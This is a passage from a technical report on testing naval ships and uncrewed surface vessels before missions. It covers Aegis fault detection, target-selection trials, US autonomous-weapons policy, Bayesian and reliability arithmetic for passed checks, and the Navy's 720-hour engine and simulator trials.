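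The last stage of the test is scoring. The crew record the results of steps whose numbers are underlined in the written procedure, so that they can be evaluated. They compare readings from dials, meters and printouts with the permitted tolerances.

When a step fails, the crew repeat it to rule out an operator's mistake, then check that the switches and settings were right for the test. They trace the fault only after these checks, usually working from the system down to the individual machine. They aren't supposed to improvise, because shortcuts can hide a real fault or lead technicians to the wrong equipment.

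Repeating a failed step is sensible, but it can hide an intermittent fault. The rudder in the earlier example responded late to 3 of 20 commands. At that rate, a single repeat would succeed 85 per cent of the time, and a busy crew could easily blame the first failure on operator error. It's safer to record both attempts and, if the second succeeds for no known reason, to keep repeating the step.

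### From a fault to a mission report

A captain deciding whether to sail needs to know what the ship can do, and a list of out-of-tolerance readings doesn't show that. On the ships the manuals describe, a readiness team of technicians lists the faults in a daily fault report. The combat systems officer uses the report to prepare a mission summary, which can grade each major function on a four-step scale and relate it to the ship's missions. Each ship can adapt the forms to its needs. The example below is invented and uses the grades full, reduced, minimal and none.

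| Fault | Function affected | Air defence | Surface warfare | Anti-submarine warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two fire control radars can't acquire a target | Aiming missiles | Reduced | Reduced | Full |
| Search radar out of line with both fire control radars | Passing targets to the missile system | Minimal | Reduced | Full |
| Sonar display restarts twice a day | Following submarines | Full | Full | Reduced |

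The second fault is the most serious of the three for a ship about to escort tankers through an area where it may come under air attack. It would look minor on a list of equipment because all three radars work. The same ship might reasonably sail that day to search for submarines, with the misalignment as an accepted defect and an order to stay out of range of enemy aircraft.

Like Berenbaum's health score, such a summary doesn't show what one more fault would do, so the captain also needs something like Roa's consequence analysis. A fifth entry, "not tested", would stop a function from keeping the grade "full" merely because nobody has tested it recently.

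### Aegis and the aim of finding every fault

The Navy automated much of this work for Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and most of its destroyers, which links radars, computers, displays and missiles. In the 1970s engineers developed the Operational Readiness Test System (ORTS) for Aegis, a computer system that monitors the equipment, runs tests and helps technicians find the faulty part. *A sophisticated test system to support modern weaponry* (1977) reports that the Aegis specification called for shipboard testing to detect 100 per cent of faults. ORTS was also meant to control maintenance and track the ship's readiness.

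Testers call this 100 per cent fault coverage, where coverage is the share of possible faults that a check would detect. Nobody can list every possible fault in a combat system beforehand, so the figure makes more sense as a goal than as something the Navy could verify.

Brazet (1993), in *AEGIS ORTS*, called ORTS a structured built-in-test system and argued that many of its techniques were still useful two decades after its design. Brazet, who worked at the defence contractor Martin Marietta, thought the Navy could upgrade such systems to form the core of maintenance for an entire ship. In a 1994 article with almost the same title, Brazet proposed a single diagnostic system for the weapons, the propulsion, and the ship's other mechanical and electrical equipment. This idea suits uncrewed ships well, since their operators need to see the condition of everything aboard in one place. But a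 good design doesn't establish how many faults a system finds on a working ship.

More recent evidence about Aegis comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports every year on how weapons perform in realistic tests. *Aegis Modernization Program*, from the fiscal year 2023 report, records concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar. Radar problems kept the Navy from completing a test planned for the destroyer USS *Preble* that August.

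A year later, DOT&E reported the same two concerns. It also described a missile defence test in March 2024 aboard USS *Jack H. Lucas*, a destroyer with a newer radar and a newer version of Aegis. Problems with both prevented the testers from collecting a significant part of the data they wanted.

In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E called one version of Aegis "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability (the share of time a system is ready for use). It had too little data to judge the other versions. The cruiser USS *Chosin* was supposed to provide some of that data in March 2025, but hull, mechanical and electrical problems shortened the test. In the 2023 report, the Navy expected to finish testing this generation of Aegis by the end of 2024, but in the 2025 report it expected to do so in fiscal year 2027.

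None of this proves that ORTS works badly. Detecting a fault doesn't prevent it, so a ship can break down too often even if its test system finds every fault. The three reports don't give the share of faults that shipboard tests found, and some of the more detailed findings are classified, so outsiders can't compare that share with the 100 per cent specified.

The two kinds of problem call for different checks before a mission. A failed radar component usually stays failed until someone replaces it, so a morning test has a good chance of catching it. Unstable software might run for six hours, freeze and restart, leaving no broken part behind. A short test at the pier will probably miss the freeze, so the crew need to run the software for a long time and count the restarts.

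### Whether the target is the right one

The daily test checks whether the weapon works. Its target is artificial, and everyone taking part knows they are supposed to shoot at it, so a system that engaged every aircraft in the sky could pass. A ship whose weapons work can still fire at the wrong aircraft, as the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* did in December 2024 when it shot down a US Navy fighter by mistake.

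To test target selection, a team has to include contacts the system should leave alone, such as friendly aircraft, airliners and fishing boats, as well as unclear cases, such as a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed. The team then has to count the hostile contacts the system ignored separately from the harmless ones it engaged. Suppose a simulated trial has 10 hostile contacts and 90 harmless ones, and the system engages 9 of the hostile contacts and 3 of the harmless ones. It has made the right choice for 96 of the 100 contacts, but 3 of the 12 it engaged, or a quarter, were harmless.

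The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to its performance in operation. For example, a good score in a trial where all the harmless aircraft fly straight along known routes provides little evidence of how the system would handle a damaged friendly jet returning low and fast.

On a crewed warship, people normally make the final identification, so a test of target selection has to include them. Software may take over more of that work. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg reporting, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets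 autonomously.

### After a software change

The main US policy on weapons that select their own targets is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version in January 2023. The current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims in part to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

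The Department of Defense requires extensive testing of all weapons. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic argued that the department's directive on autonomous weapons could make them easier to develop instead of controlling them adequately.

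If a change alters how the weapon operates, including a change that comes from machine learning, the directive requires testers to evaluate the weapon again to make sure it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. The usual method is regression testing, in which engineers rerun earlier tests on the new version and look for differences.

After changing a weapon that selects targets, engineers need to rerun both the daily test and the trial that includes harmless contacts. The daily test could reveal a fault such as a new message format that delays the order to the launcher without affecting identification. But if engineers retrain the software that sorts contacts into hostile and harmless, the daily test might give the same results as before, because its only target is one the crew have already decided to engage. The change would show up only in a trial with harmless contacts,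 and only if the team had kept the old version's results for comparison.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so anyone approving a software change should confirm which version is in force.

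More detailed guidance comes in manuals and guidebooks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning tests under realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests, during development, and the Department of Defense (2025) completed a companion guidebook for autonomous systems that September. Instructions and manuals set out what is required and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. A team that departs from a guidebook has therefore not necessarily broken a rule.

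On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that limits repeat safety reviews of weapons used against drones. The military services may not repeat a review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

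This restriction is reasonable for a system that hasn't changed, since a second review would delay a useful weapon and probably find nothing new. Software updates are harder, because "material" is as hard to judge in advance as "major" is in the IMO's code. An update that can affect which targets a weapon selects should count as material even if it is only a few lines long.

Testing before release also can't cover everything a weapon will meet in service, so someone has to keep monitoring it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small,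 and some projects were at an early stage. Without monitoring, though, a crew's own anomaly records may be the first evidence that an update has changed what the weapon treats as a target.

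## How much a passed check proves

A pass makes a fault less likely but doesn't rule it out. How much less likely depends on how common the fault is, what share of such faults the check detects (its coverage), and how long the equipment ran during the check. The failure rates, coverages and costs below are illustrative unless a source is named, and a shore team would need to replace them with figures from its own records.

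### What a pass and an alarm are worth

Suppose that 5 per cent of departing ships have a standby pump with a latent fault. The pump's built-in test has 90 per cent fault coverage and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of healthy pumps. Over 1,000 departures, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pump | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy pump | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

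Of the 936 pumps that passed, 5 are faulty, so a pass reduces the chance of a fault from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. About 70 per cent of the alarms (45 of 64) are real.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence. If p is the chance of a fault beforehand, c the coverage and f the false alarm rate, then:

chance of a fault after a pass = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

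chance of a fault after an alarm = pc ÷ [pc + (1 − p)f]

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses the same rule to work out how much a series of tests without failures should change an expert's opinion of a piece of software.

If better maintenance reduces the share of faulty pumps to 0.5 per cent, 50 pumps will be faulty in 10,000 departures. The test catches 45 of them but also raises 199 false alarms among the 9,950 healthy pumps, so only 45 of the 244 alarms, or about 18 per cent, are real. The test is as good as before, but each alarm is less likely to be real because there are many more healthy pumps for each faulty one.

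An alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 200 to nearly 1 in 5. Operators who learn that four alarms in five are false may start to ignore them, which would be a mistake, but the number of false alarms is a good reason to run a different test before taking the pump apart.

False alarms also add up over a long checklist. If a healthy ship goes through 40 automatic checks, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 55 per cent chance of at least one. A rule that no ship may sail with an alarm showing would delay more than half of the healthy ships.

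The coverage figure is also uncertain. If engineers planted ten faults and the test found nine, the true coverage could be as low as 61 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If coverage were any lower, the test would find nine or more of the ten faults less than one time in 20. In the original example, 61 per cent coverage would leave about a 2 per cent chance of a fault after a pass, roughly four times the first answer. Even this figure holds only if the planted faults resemble the ones that occur in service.

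### The time since the last full test

A fire pump can fail while idle, and nobody will know until someone tries to start it. How long it stays broken depends on how often the crew test it.

Suppose such pumps fail at a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours. The chance that a pump fails between two tests is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the interval. The failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average the pump is broken for half of it. This gives the share of time for which the pump is unavailable:

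average unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Lundteigen and Rausand derive simplified formulas for the average probability of failure on demand in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. At a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour, the probability is 0.00001 × 24 ÷ 2, or 0.012 per cent, with a full test every day. With a full test once a year (every 8,760 hours), it is 4.4 per cent.

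Most ships would do something in between. A daily test might start the pump without checking that it delivers full pressure at the far end of the ship, and so find only 70 per cent of the possible faults. A yearly test finds the rest. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, treat this problem by splitting the failure rate according to the coverage of the test:

- faults the daily test can find: 0.7 × 0.00001 × 24 ÷ 2 = 0.008 per cent;
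- faults only the yearly test can find: 0.3 × 0.00001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 1.314 per cent.

The pump's total unavailability is about 1.3 per cent, and more than 99 per cent of that comes from faults that the daily test can't detect. Testing the pump twice a day would therefore barely reduce it. Doing the full test every six months would halve the unavailability, and raising the daily test's coverage to 90 per cent would reduce it to about 0.45 per cent.

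For a go/no-go decision, the average matters less than the date of the last full test. Ten months after that test, the chance that the pump has a fault the daily test can't find is about 2.2 per cent. If the crew do the full test the day before departure, that chance falls to nearly zero. Ships don't always sail on a regular schedule, so partial tests may happen at irregular intervals. Jin and Rausand's *Reliability of safety-instrumented systems subject to partial testing and common-cause failures* gives formulas that allow for this.

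Lundteigen and Rausand prefer this measure for equipment that has to act less than once a year, which fits a fire pump but not the steering, where many failures are noticed immediately. The formula is also valid only if someone repairs the pump soon after a test finds the fault. If a test fails on the third day, with the USV in mid-ocean, the remote operator learns of the fault, but the pump stays broken until the vessel returns. Over a 720-hour mission, a pump that was fault-free at departure will be unavailable for 0.36 per cent of the time on average, however often the vessel tests it.

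### A month without a failure

For equipment that runs continuously, the calculation is instead based on how long it has run without failing. One example is the 720-hour trial that Congress requires for the propulsion and electrical plant of some uncrewed ships.

The usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so a plant still running after 700 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. If M is the mean time between failures, the chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−t/M), where e is about 2.718.

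A 720-hour run without a failure supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a mean time between failures (M) of only about 240 hours. This figure comes from solving e^(−720/M) = 0.05, which gives 720/M = 3.0. A plant with that M would have a 1-in-20 chance of completing 720 hours without a failure, whether in a test or on a mission. The real plant is probably much better, but one clean run can't establish that.

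In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that, for an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system, the best estimate of its chance of running another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without failure, is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 720 failure-free hours, the chance of another 720 is therefore 50 per cent. By the same formula, a vessel that ran without failure through the US Navy's 26-hour trial has about a 21 per cent chance of covering the full distance the Navy specified, which takes 100 hours, without failure. This estimate is surely too low for a vessel with well-known diesel engines, because nobody starts with no knowledge of those, but it may be more accurate for new control software.

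Suppose the owner wants to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a vessel has at least a 90 per cent chance of completing a 720-hour mission. A vessel whose chance was only just below 90 per cent would complete n missions in a row with a probability of about 0.9ⁿ. This probability is 5.2 per cent for 28 missions and 4.7 per cent for 29, so the owner needs 29 missions without a failure to bring it below 5 per cent. That takes 20,880 hours, or about 2.4 years. Bishop and colleagues use essentially the same arithmetic in a software testing example, where 4,602 demands without a failure support a claim, at 99 per cent confidence, of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

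If the vessel fails on one of its runs, the owner needs 46 runs instead of 29 to support the same claim, even if they change nothing on board in response to the failure.

If the failure rate is constant, ten identical vessels could share the 20,880 hours and finish in 87 days. But many problems at sea take time to develop. A program that doesn't release memory, for example, may run well for 20 days and then stop. Ten vessels that each run for 72 hours would miss this fault, even though they run for 720 hours in total. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, points out that a rate that changes over time requires even more testing, because testers have to measure it at each stage of the mission. This is a strong reason to run trials that last at least as long as the mission.

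The calculation also depends on the tests representing real use and the testers recognising every failure, two assumptions that Bishop and colleagues state for software. Neither is safe to assume for a ship. A run in calm summer water provides little evidence about how the system will behave in winter, and testers may log a delayed response as a success.

### Failures with a shared cause

A spare machine helps a lot if the two machines fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of two cooling pumps has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a mission. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 mission in 10,000.

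Now suppose that a tenth of the failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a wrong setting in the software that controls them. The shared cause stops both pumps on 0.1 per cent of missions, and separate failures on the same mission add 0.008 per cent. The chance of losing both is about 11 times what it would be if the pumps failed independently. A third identical pump would barely change this, because the wrong setting would stop it too.

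Engineers call the shared fraction (here 0.1) the beta factor. Jin and Rausand include it in their test-interval formulas and allow different values for different kinds of failure. The second pump still reduces the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. Eriksen likewise found in case studies that extra machinery can make uncrewed ships significantly less likely to fail. To reduce the risk further, the designer would have to give the spare pump a different controller or power supply.

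The same reasoning applies to repeating a test. In the first example, 5 faulty pumps in 1,000 passed the built-in test. If the misses were random, a second run would catch nine-tenths of them and reduce the chance of a fault after two passes to about 0.05 per cent. But a built-in test usually misses a fault because it doesn't exercise the part concerned. If that is true of 4 of the 5 faults, a second run can find only the fifth, and the chance of a fault after two passes is about 0.45 per cent. A functional test that opens the valves and measures the flow would help more than repeating the built-in test ten times.

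A designer can protect against programming errors by having separate teams write their own versions of a program, which then vote on the output. To illustrate the theoretical benefit, Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each run once per second and give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, the chance that two versions are wrong together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million.

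Butler and Finelli also described the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at 99 per cent confidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, results like this occur because different teams make similar mistakes and some inputs are harder for everybody. For example, a small wooden boat in heavy rain might cause three separately written collision-avoidance programs to fail. Having several versions still improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

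Successive runs of a program can depend on one another. Suppose steering software fails on 1 per cent of commands on average. If the failures were independent, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 commands without a failure. But if the failures occur only in a rare sea state, in streaks of about 100 commands, the same software has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all 1,000, because the sea state will probably not occur during the test.

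For this reason, Salako and Zhao (2022) warned in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, from the same year, shows that if assessors have too little confidence in the software before testing, a long series of successes will eventually make them less confident that it is reliable enough. In some cases, they would be more confident if they had seen a few failures. Roughly speaking, a perfect record is as consistent with software whose failures cluster as with reliable software, while a few isolated failures would be evidence against clustering.

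### Software that must almost never fail

The trials above concern fairly modest reliability. A 90 per cent chance of completing 720 hours corresponds to one failure in about 6,800 hours. Aircraft makers face much stricter requirements, which led to the classic argument that testing alone is not enough.

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software allowed at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

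Finding and fixing errors doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed errors from a program one at a time. Over six recorded stages, the program's probability of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.08 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 corrections. But the last of those 23 errors would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

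Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure increased less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause failures most often first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

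Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing for the same requirement, if testers can try each input in a tenth of a second. They doubted that this would help with real-time control, where inputs arrive many times a second. Faster computers have since made large simulated trials practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but thought the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software.

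IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety-related electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing when engineers validate the most critical software, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Only some of a ship's functions need such extreme figures. One failure in 6,800 hours may be acceptable for a propulsion controller, and a determined owner could demonstrate that rate over a few years. A navy would want its missile system to fire at friendly aircraft far less often than that, and no affordable trial could prove such a low rate.

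One option is to lower the reliability required of the software. Bishop and colleagues describe this approach at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software-based protection system at first had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a back-up. Later tests supported the relaxed requirement with high confidence. A shipowner could do something similar by thoroughly testing the simple, independent override that the IMO's code calls for.

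### What earlier evidence can add

A 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues partly addresses the problem of testing. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, combines test results with what an expert already believes from other evidence, such as the quality of the design or the record of similar systems.

The expert has to make only one statement, such as "I am 99 per cent confident that this software fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands." The method then uses the most pessimistic set of detailed beliefs that fits this statement. Before any testing, the worst case is a 99 per cent chance that the software fails on exactly 1 in 2,000 demands and a 1 per cent chance that it always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01, or about 1 in 95.

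A single success rules out software that always fails. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure falls to about 1 in 1,750, which is close to the expert's original claim. Without that claim as a starting point, a tester would need thousands of failure-free demands to support a similar conclusion. Most of the confidence still comes from the expert, however, and 50 failure-free demands would not reveal whether the expert was badly wrong.

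The result also never gets better than 1 in 2,000, however long the clean record, unless the expert allows some chance that the software has no faults. Having no faults is plausible for a short program that checks whether a valve is open, but much less so for a navigation system.

A ship needs its software to work for a whole mission, not just on the next demand. Bishop and colleagues warned against multiplying the result for one demand to get a figure for the mission, because the most pessimistic beliefs differ between the two cases. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) give formulas for the lowest chance of handling a stated number of future demands after any record of successes and failures. The formulas assume that demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from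 independence can have a significant effect.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how much an old test record still counts in new conditions. In its road-vehicle example, 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions support 84.4 per cent confidence on their own. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this to 89.9 per cent, and further old evidence adds almost nothing. The example is favourable because adverse scenarios were rarer in the new conditions (9 per cent, against 14 per cent before). A USV tested near the coast and then sent across an ocean would face more adverse scenarios than before, so its owner should claim less from the coastal record.

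Another approach is to gain the experience in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which early use limits the possible harm and each safe period justifies slightly riskier use. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a cautious rule of thumb for the length of each stage. An owner who knows nothing else about the vessel and wants a 90 per cent chance of a clean mission should make it no longer than a ninth of the clean hours so far. After 720 clean hours, that allows an 80-hour mission, ideally within reach of a tug.

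### When another check is worth its delay

Another check is worth doing if it can be expected to prevent more harm than it causes, including delay, false alarms and the chance that the check itself damages something. For example, a technician might leave a connector loose after opening a cabinet to measure a voltage, or forget to reopen a valve they closed for a test.

The ship's pump has passed its built-in test but still has a 0.53 per cent chance of being faulty. Suppose a six-hour functional test would find 80 per cent of the remaining faults, and a pump failure at sea would cost $5 million. We can leave out the cost of repairing the pump, because the owner would have to pay it sooner or later.

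| Effect of the extra check | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents failures at sea | 0.53% × 80% × $5 million | +$21,000 |
| Delays the ship | 6 hours × $2,000 | −$12,000 |
| Raises false alarms | 2% × $50,000 | −$1,000 |
| Introduces new faults | 0.1% × $5 million | −$5,000 |

The check is worth about $3,000, slightly more than it costs. If the failure could cost the owner a $40 million vessel, the check would be worth well over $100,000. If the delay meant missing a convoy or good weather, the delay could easily cost more than $12,000, and sailing would be the better choice.

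The last row of the table is the most important. The check removes a 0.43 per cent risk and adds a 0.1 per cent risk. If it introduced a fault 0.5 per cent of the time, it would leave the ship worse off, and the loss would be larger for a more expensive ship. This can happen when people keep taking apart equipment that has already passed good tests. The risk of introducing faults is a reason to prefer checks that leave the equipment as it is, such as reading a log or running the pump through its normal controls.

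Replacing a pump after every alarm reduces faults only if alarms are right more often than replacements go wrong. In the example with rare faults, an alarm was right 18 per cent of the time, so if 5 per cent of replacements go wrong, this policy removes more faults than it creates. If an alarm is right only 3 per cent of the time, the policy creates more faults than it removes. A second, different test would be a better response, since it could show whether there is anything to repair.

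Software repairs are harder to judge because there may be no limit to the damage a bad one can do. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most models of software reliability assume perfect corrections, or average out the effects of bad ones, although a correction can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. The only way they saw to become confident in a correction was to run the software for a long time without the correction causing a failure. A team that installs a patch the night before departure therefore can't simply count the old version's failure-free hours towards the new one. If the original fault is rare and the crew know how to work around it, it may be safer to accept the fault, sail, and install the patch when there is time to test it.

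## Bench and simulator trials of engines, control software and fault detectors

Congress has worried for years about whether a USV's engines could last an ocean crossing without an engineer, so its defence authorisation act for 2021 required the Navy to complete a 720-hour engine test before the large USV programme could enter formal development.

### Thirty days without maintenance

The first team to pass ran a diesel generator on land in Chesapeake, Virginia. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command's *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023), the team did 100 hours of pre-testing and then ran the generator for 720 hours without a break. The rules allowed no human intervention and no preventive or corrective maintenance during those 30 days.

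NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones* (2024) defines success as the engine system showing no failure or issue that would require any maintenance during 30 days on an uncrewed ship. A leaking seal that an engineer could tighten in a minute would presumably count as a failure, even if the engine kept running.

By December 2024, six engine systems had passed, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024):

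| Team | Engine system | Test site |
|---|---|---|
| Bollinger, for Caterpillar | Caterpillar 3512C generator engine, 1,550 kW | Chesapeake, Virginia |
| Fincantieri Marinette Marine, for Caterpillar | Caterpillar 3516 propulsion engine, 2,300 kW, with its fuel and lubricating oil systems | Chesapeake, Virginia |
| Gibbs & Cox, for Cummins | Cummins QSK95 engine with an ABB generator | San Antonio, Texas |
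| Huntington Ingalls, for MTU | MTU 20V 4000 M93L propulsion engine | Not stated; run with the US Coast Guard |
| L3Harris, for Cummins | Cummins QSK60 propulsion engine and QSM11 generator set | Camden, New Jersey |
| Austal USA | MTU 8V4000M24S engine | Tooele, Utah |

The main strength of these trials is that any failure would have been a real one, because nobody planted faults in the engines. But a clean 720-hour run supports a mean time between failures of only about 240 hours, and NAVSEA announced the passes without giving the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because an engine that fails once in 720 hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt and a 75 per cent chance of passing at least once in three. The Austal trial lasted 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September 2024, although 820 hours of running takes only about 34 days. The team may have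 spent the rest on preparation and inspection, or may have had to start again.

A test bench also leaves out many of the conditions an engine faces at sea. The floor doesn't roll, so oil always covers the oil pump's intake. In Utah, hundreds of miles from the ocean, the air carries little sea salt and no seaweed clogs the cooling system. A test team can supply clean fuel, while heavy weather may stir up water and dirt from the bottom of a ship's tanks. Waves also change the load on a ship's propeller every few seconds.

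The 720-hour test runs the engine continuously, so the engine starts only once. On a mission, the machinery control system might start and stop it dozens of times. An engine could therefore pass the test and still fail to start on the second day at sea because of a valve switch.

### The rule for the 2026 purchases

Congress repealed the 2021 rule in December 2025 and wrote a new one, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces. Any contract to build medium or large USVs must now include a demonstration of at least 720 continuous hours without maintenance or repair. The builder can do this on land or at sea, but the equipment must match the vessel's in "form, fit, and function".

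The main change is that the Navy no longer needs the test result before it can develop the ship. It can sign the contract first, but can't accept delivery until the Secretary of the Navy certifies that the demonstration succeeded. Until then, it can't pay more than 80 per cent in contract financing, or 90 per cent to a small business.

As worded, this law covers the 30 medium USVs that the Navy ordered in September 2026, so their three builders should still have to complete a 720-hour demonstration. The team of one builder, Huntington Ingalls, already passed in the earlier trials, but it is unclear whether that result would count. At a minimum, the new vessels would need to have the same engine in a similar arrangement.

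Read literally, the wording also lets a builder test only one system, because it requires a demonstration on "any of" two, the main propulsion and the electrical plant. The list doesn't include steering or navigation.

The Navy tested navigation separately, at sea. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program* describes a plan for the 2026 trials with two days on perception, three on collision avoidance and safety exercises, and one on a long-endurance mission. The engines in the earlier trials ran for a month without the navigation software, while the navigation software had to run for about a day on the endurance mission. Neither trial tested how the engines and navigation software behave together in the third week of operation.

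Some of the vessels in the sea trials might not have been the final design. When the Navy announced the competition in March 2026, Rebecca Gassler, who then ran its robotic systems portfolio, expected some companies to test their autonomy software in stand-in boats. According to TWZ's *Navy's Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again*, she said the finished vessels would have to repeat the full endurance test, by which she probably meant the one at sea. They would also need a full regression test of the autonomy software once it was connected to the production vessel's controls. This is sensible because software that steered one boat well may send its commands too early or too late for another boat's engines.

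### Planting a fault in a simulated ship

Sea trials after every software change would take too long, so engineers do much of this testing on a simulated ship. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller is connected to a computer that simulates the vessel. If the controller commands 10 degrees of rudder, the computer calculates how the rudder and hull would respond. It then sends back the rudder angle, heading and speed that the ship's sensors would report, and repeats this many times a second.

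To inject a fault, the tester changes one of the signals. Suppose a controller is holding a heading of 090 degrees and receives signals from two gyrocompasses. The tester freezes the signal from compass A at 090, then simulates a wind that turns the bow half a degree per second. After 20 seconds, compass A still reads 090 but compass B reads 100. A controller that relies on compass A will let the ship drift off course without raising an alarm.

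A better controller compares the compasses and raises an alarm when they disagree by more than, say, 3 degrees. Two readings don't show which compass is wrong, so the specification has to state what should happen next, such as a check against the satellite positions or a call to the remote operator. Otherwise the tester has no basis for passing or failing the result.

The tester can then make the signal vanish, drift slowly, jump or arrive late, and combine these faults with bad weather or a lost data link. Each variation takes minutes and endangers nobody. The Navy's 2026 solicitation, as reproduced by TWZ, lists an emergency stop as a desired feature. The stop shuts down the propulsion engines and leaves the vessel drifting. A tester could trigger it a hundred times in a simulated shipping lane, which would be reckless with a real vessel.

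All of these faults are simulated, and the tester has to think of them in advance. Injecting them at the controller's input also bypasses the sensor and its wiring, so the team still needs to test the real sensors at the pier.

Engineers can also replace the controller with software and run everything on ordinary computers, which is cheaper and often much faster. One version is co-simulation, in which separate models of the engine, hull, navigation system and other parts run side by side and exchange values at set times. Suppliers can provide their models in compiled form, so a shore team can test their navigation software without seeing the source code.

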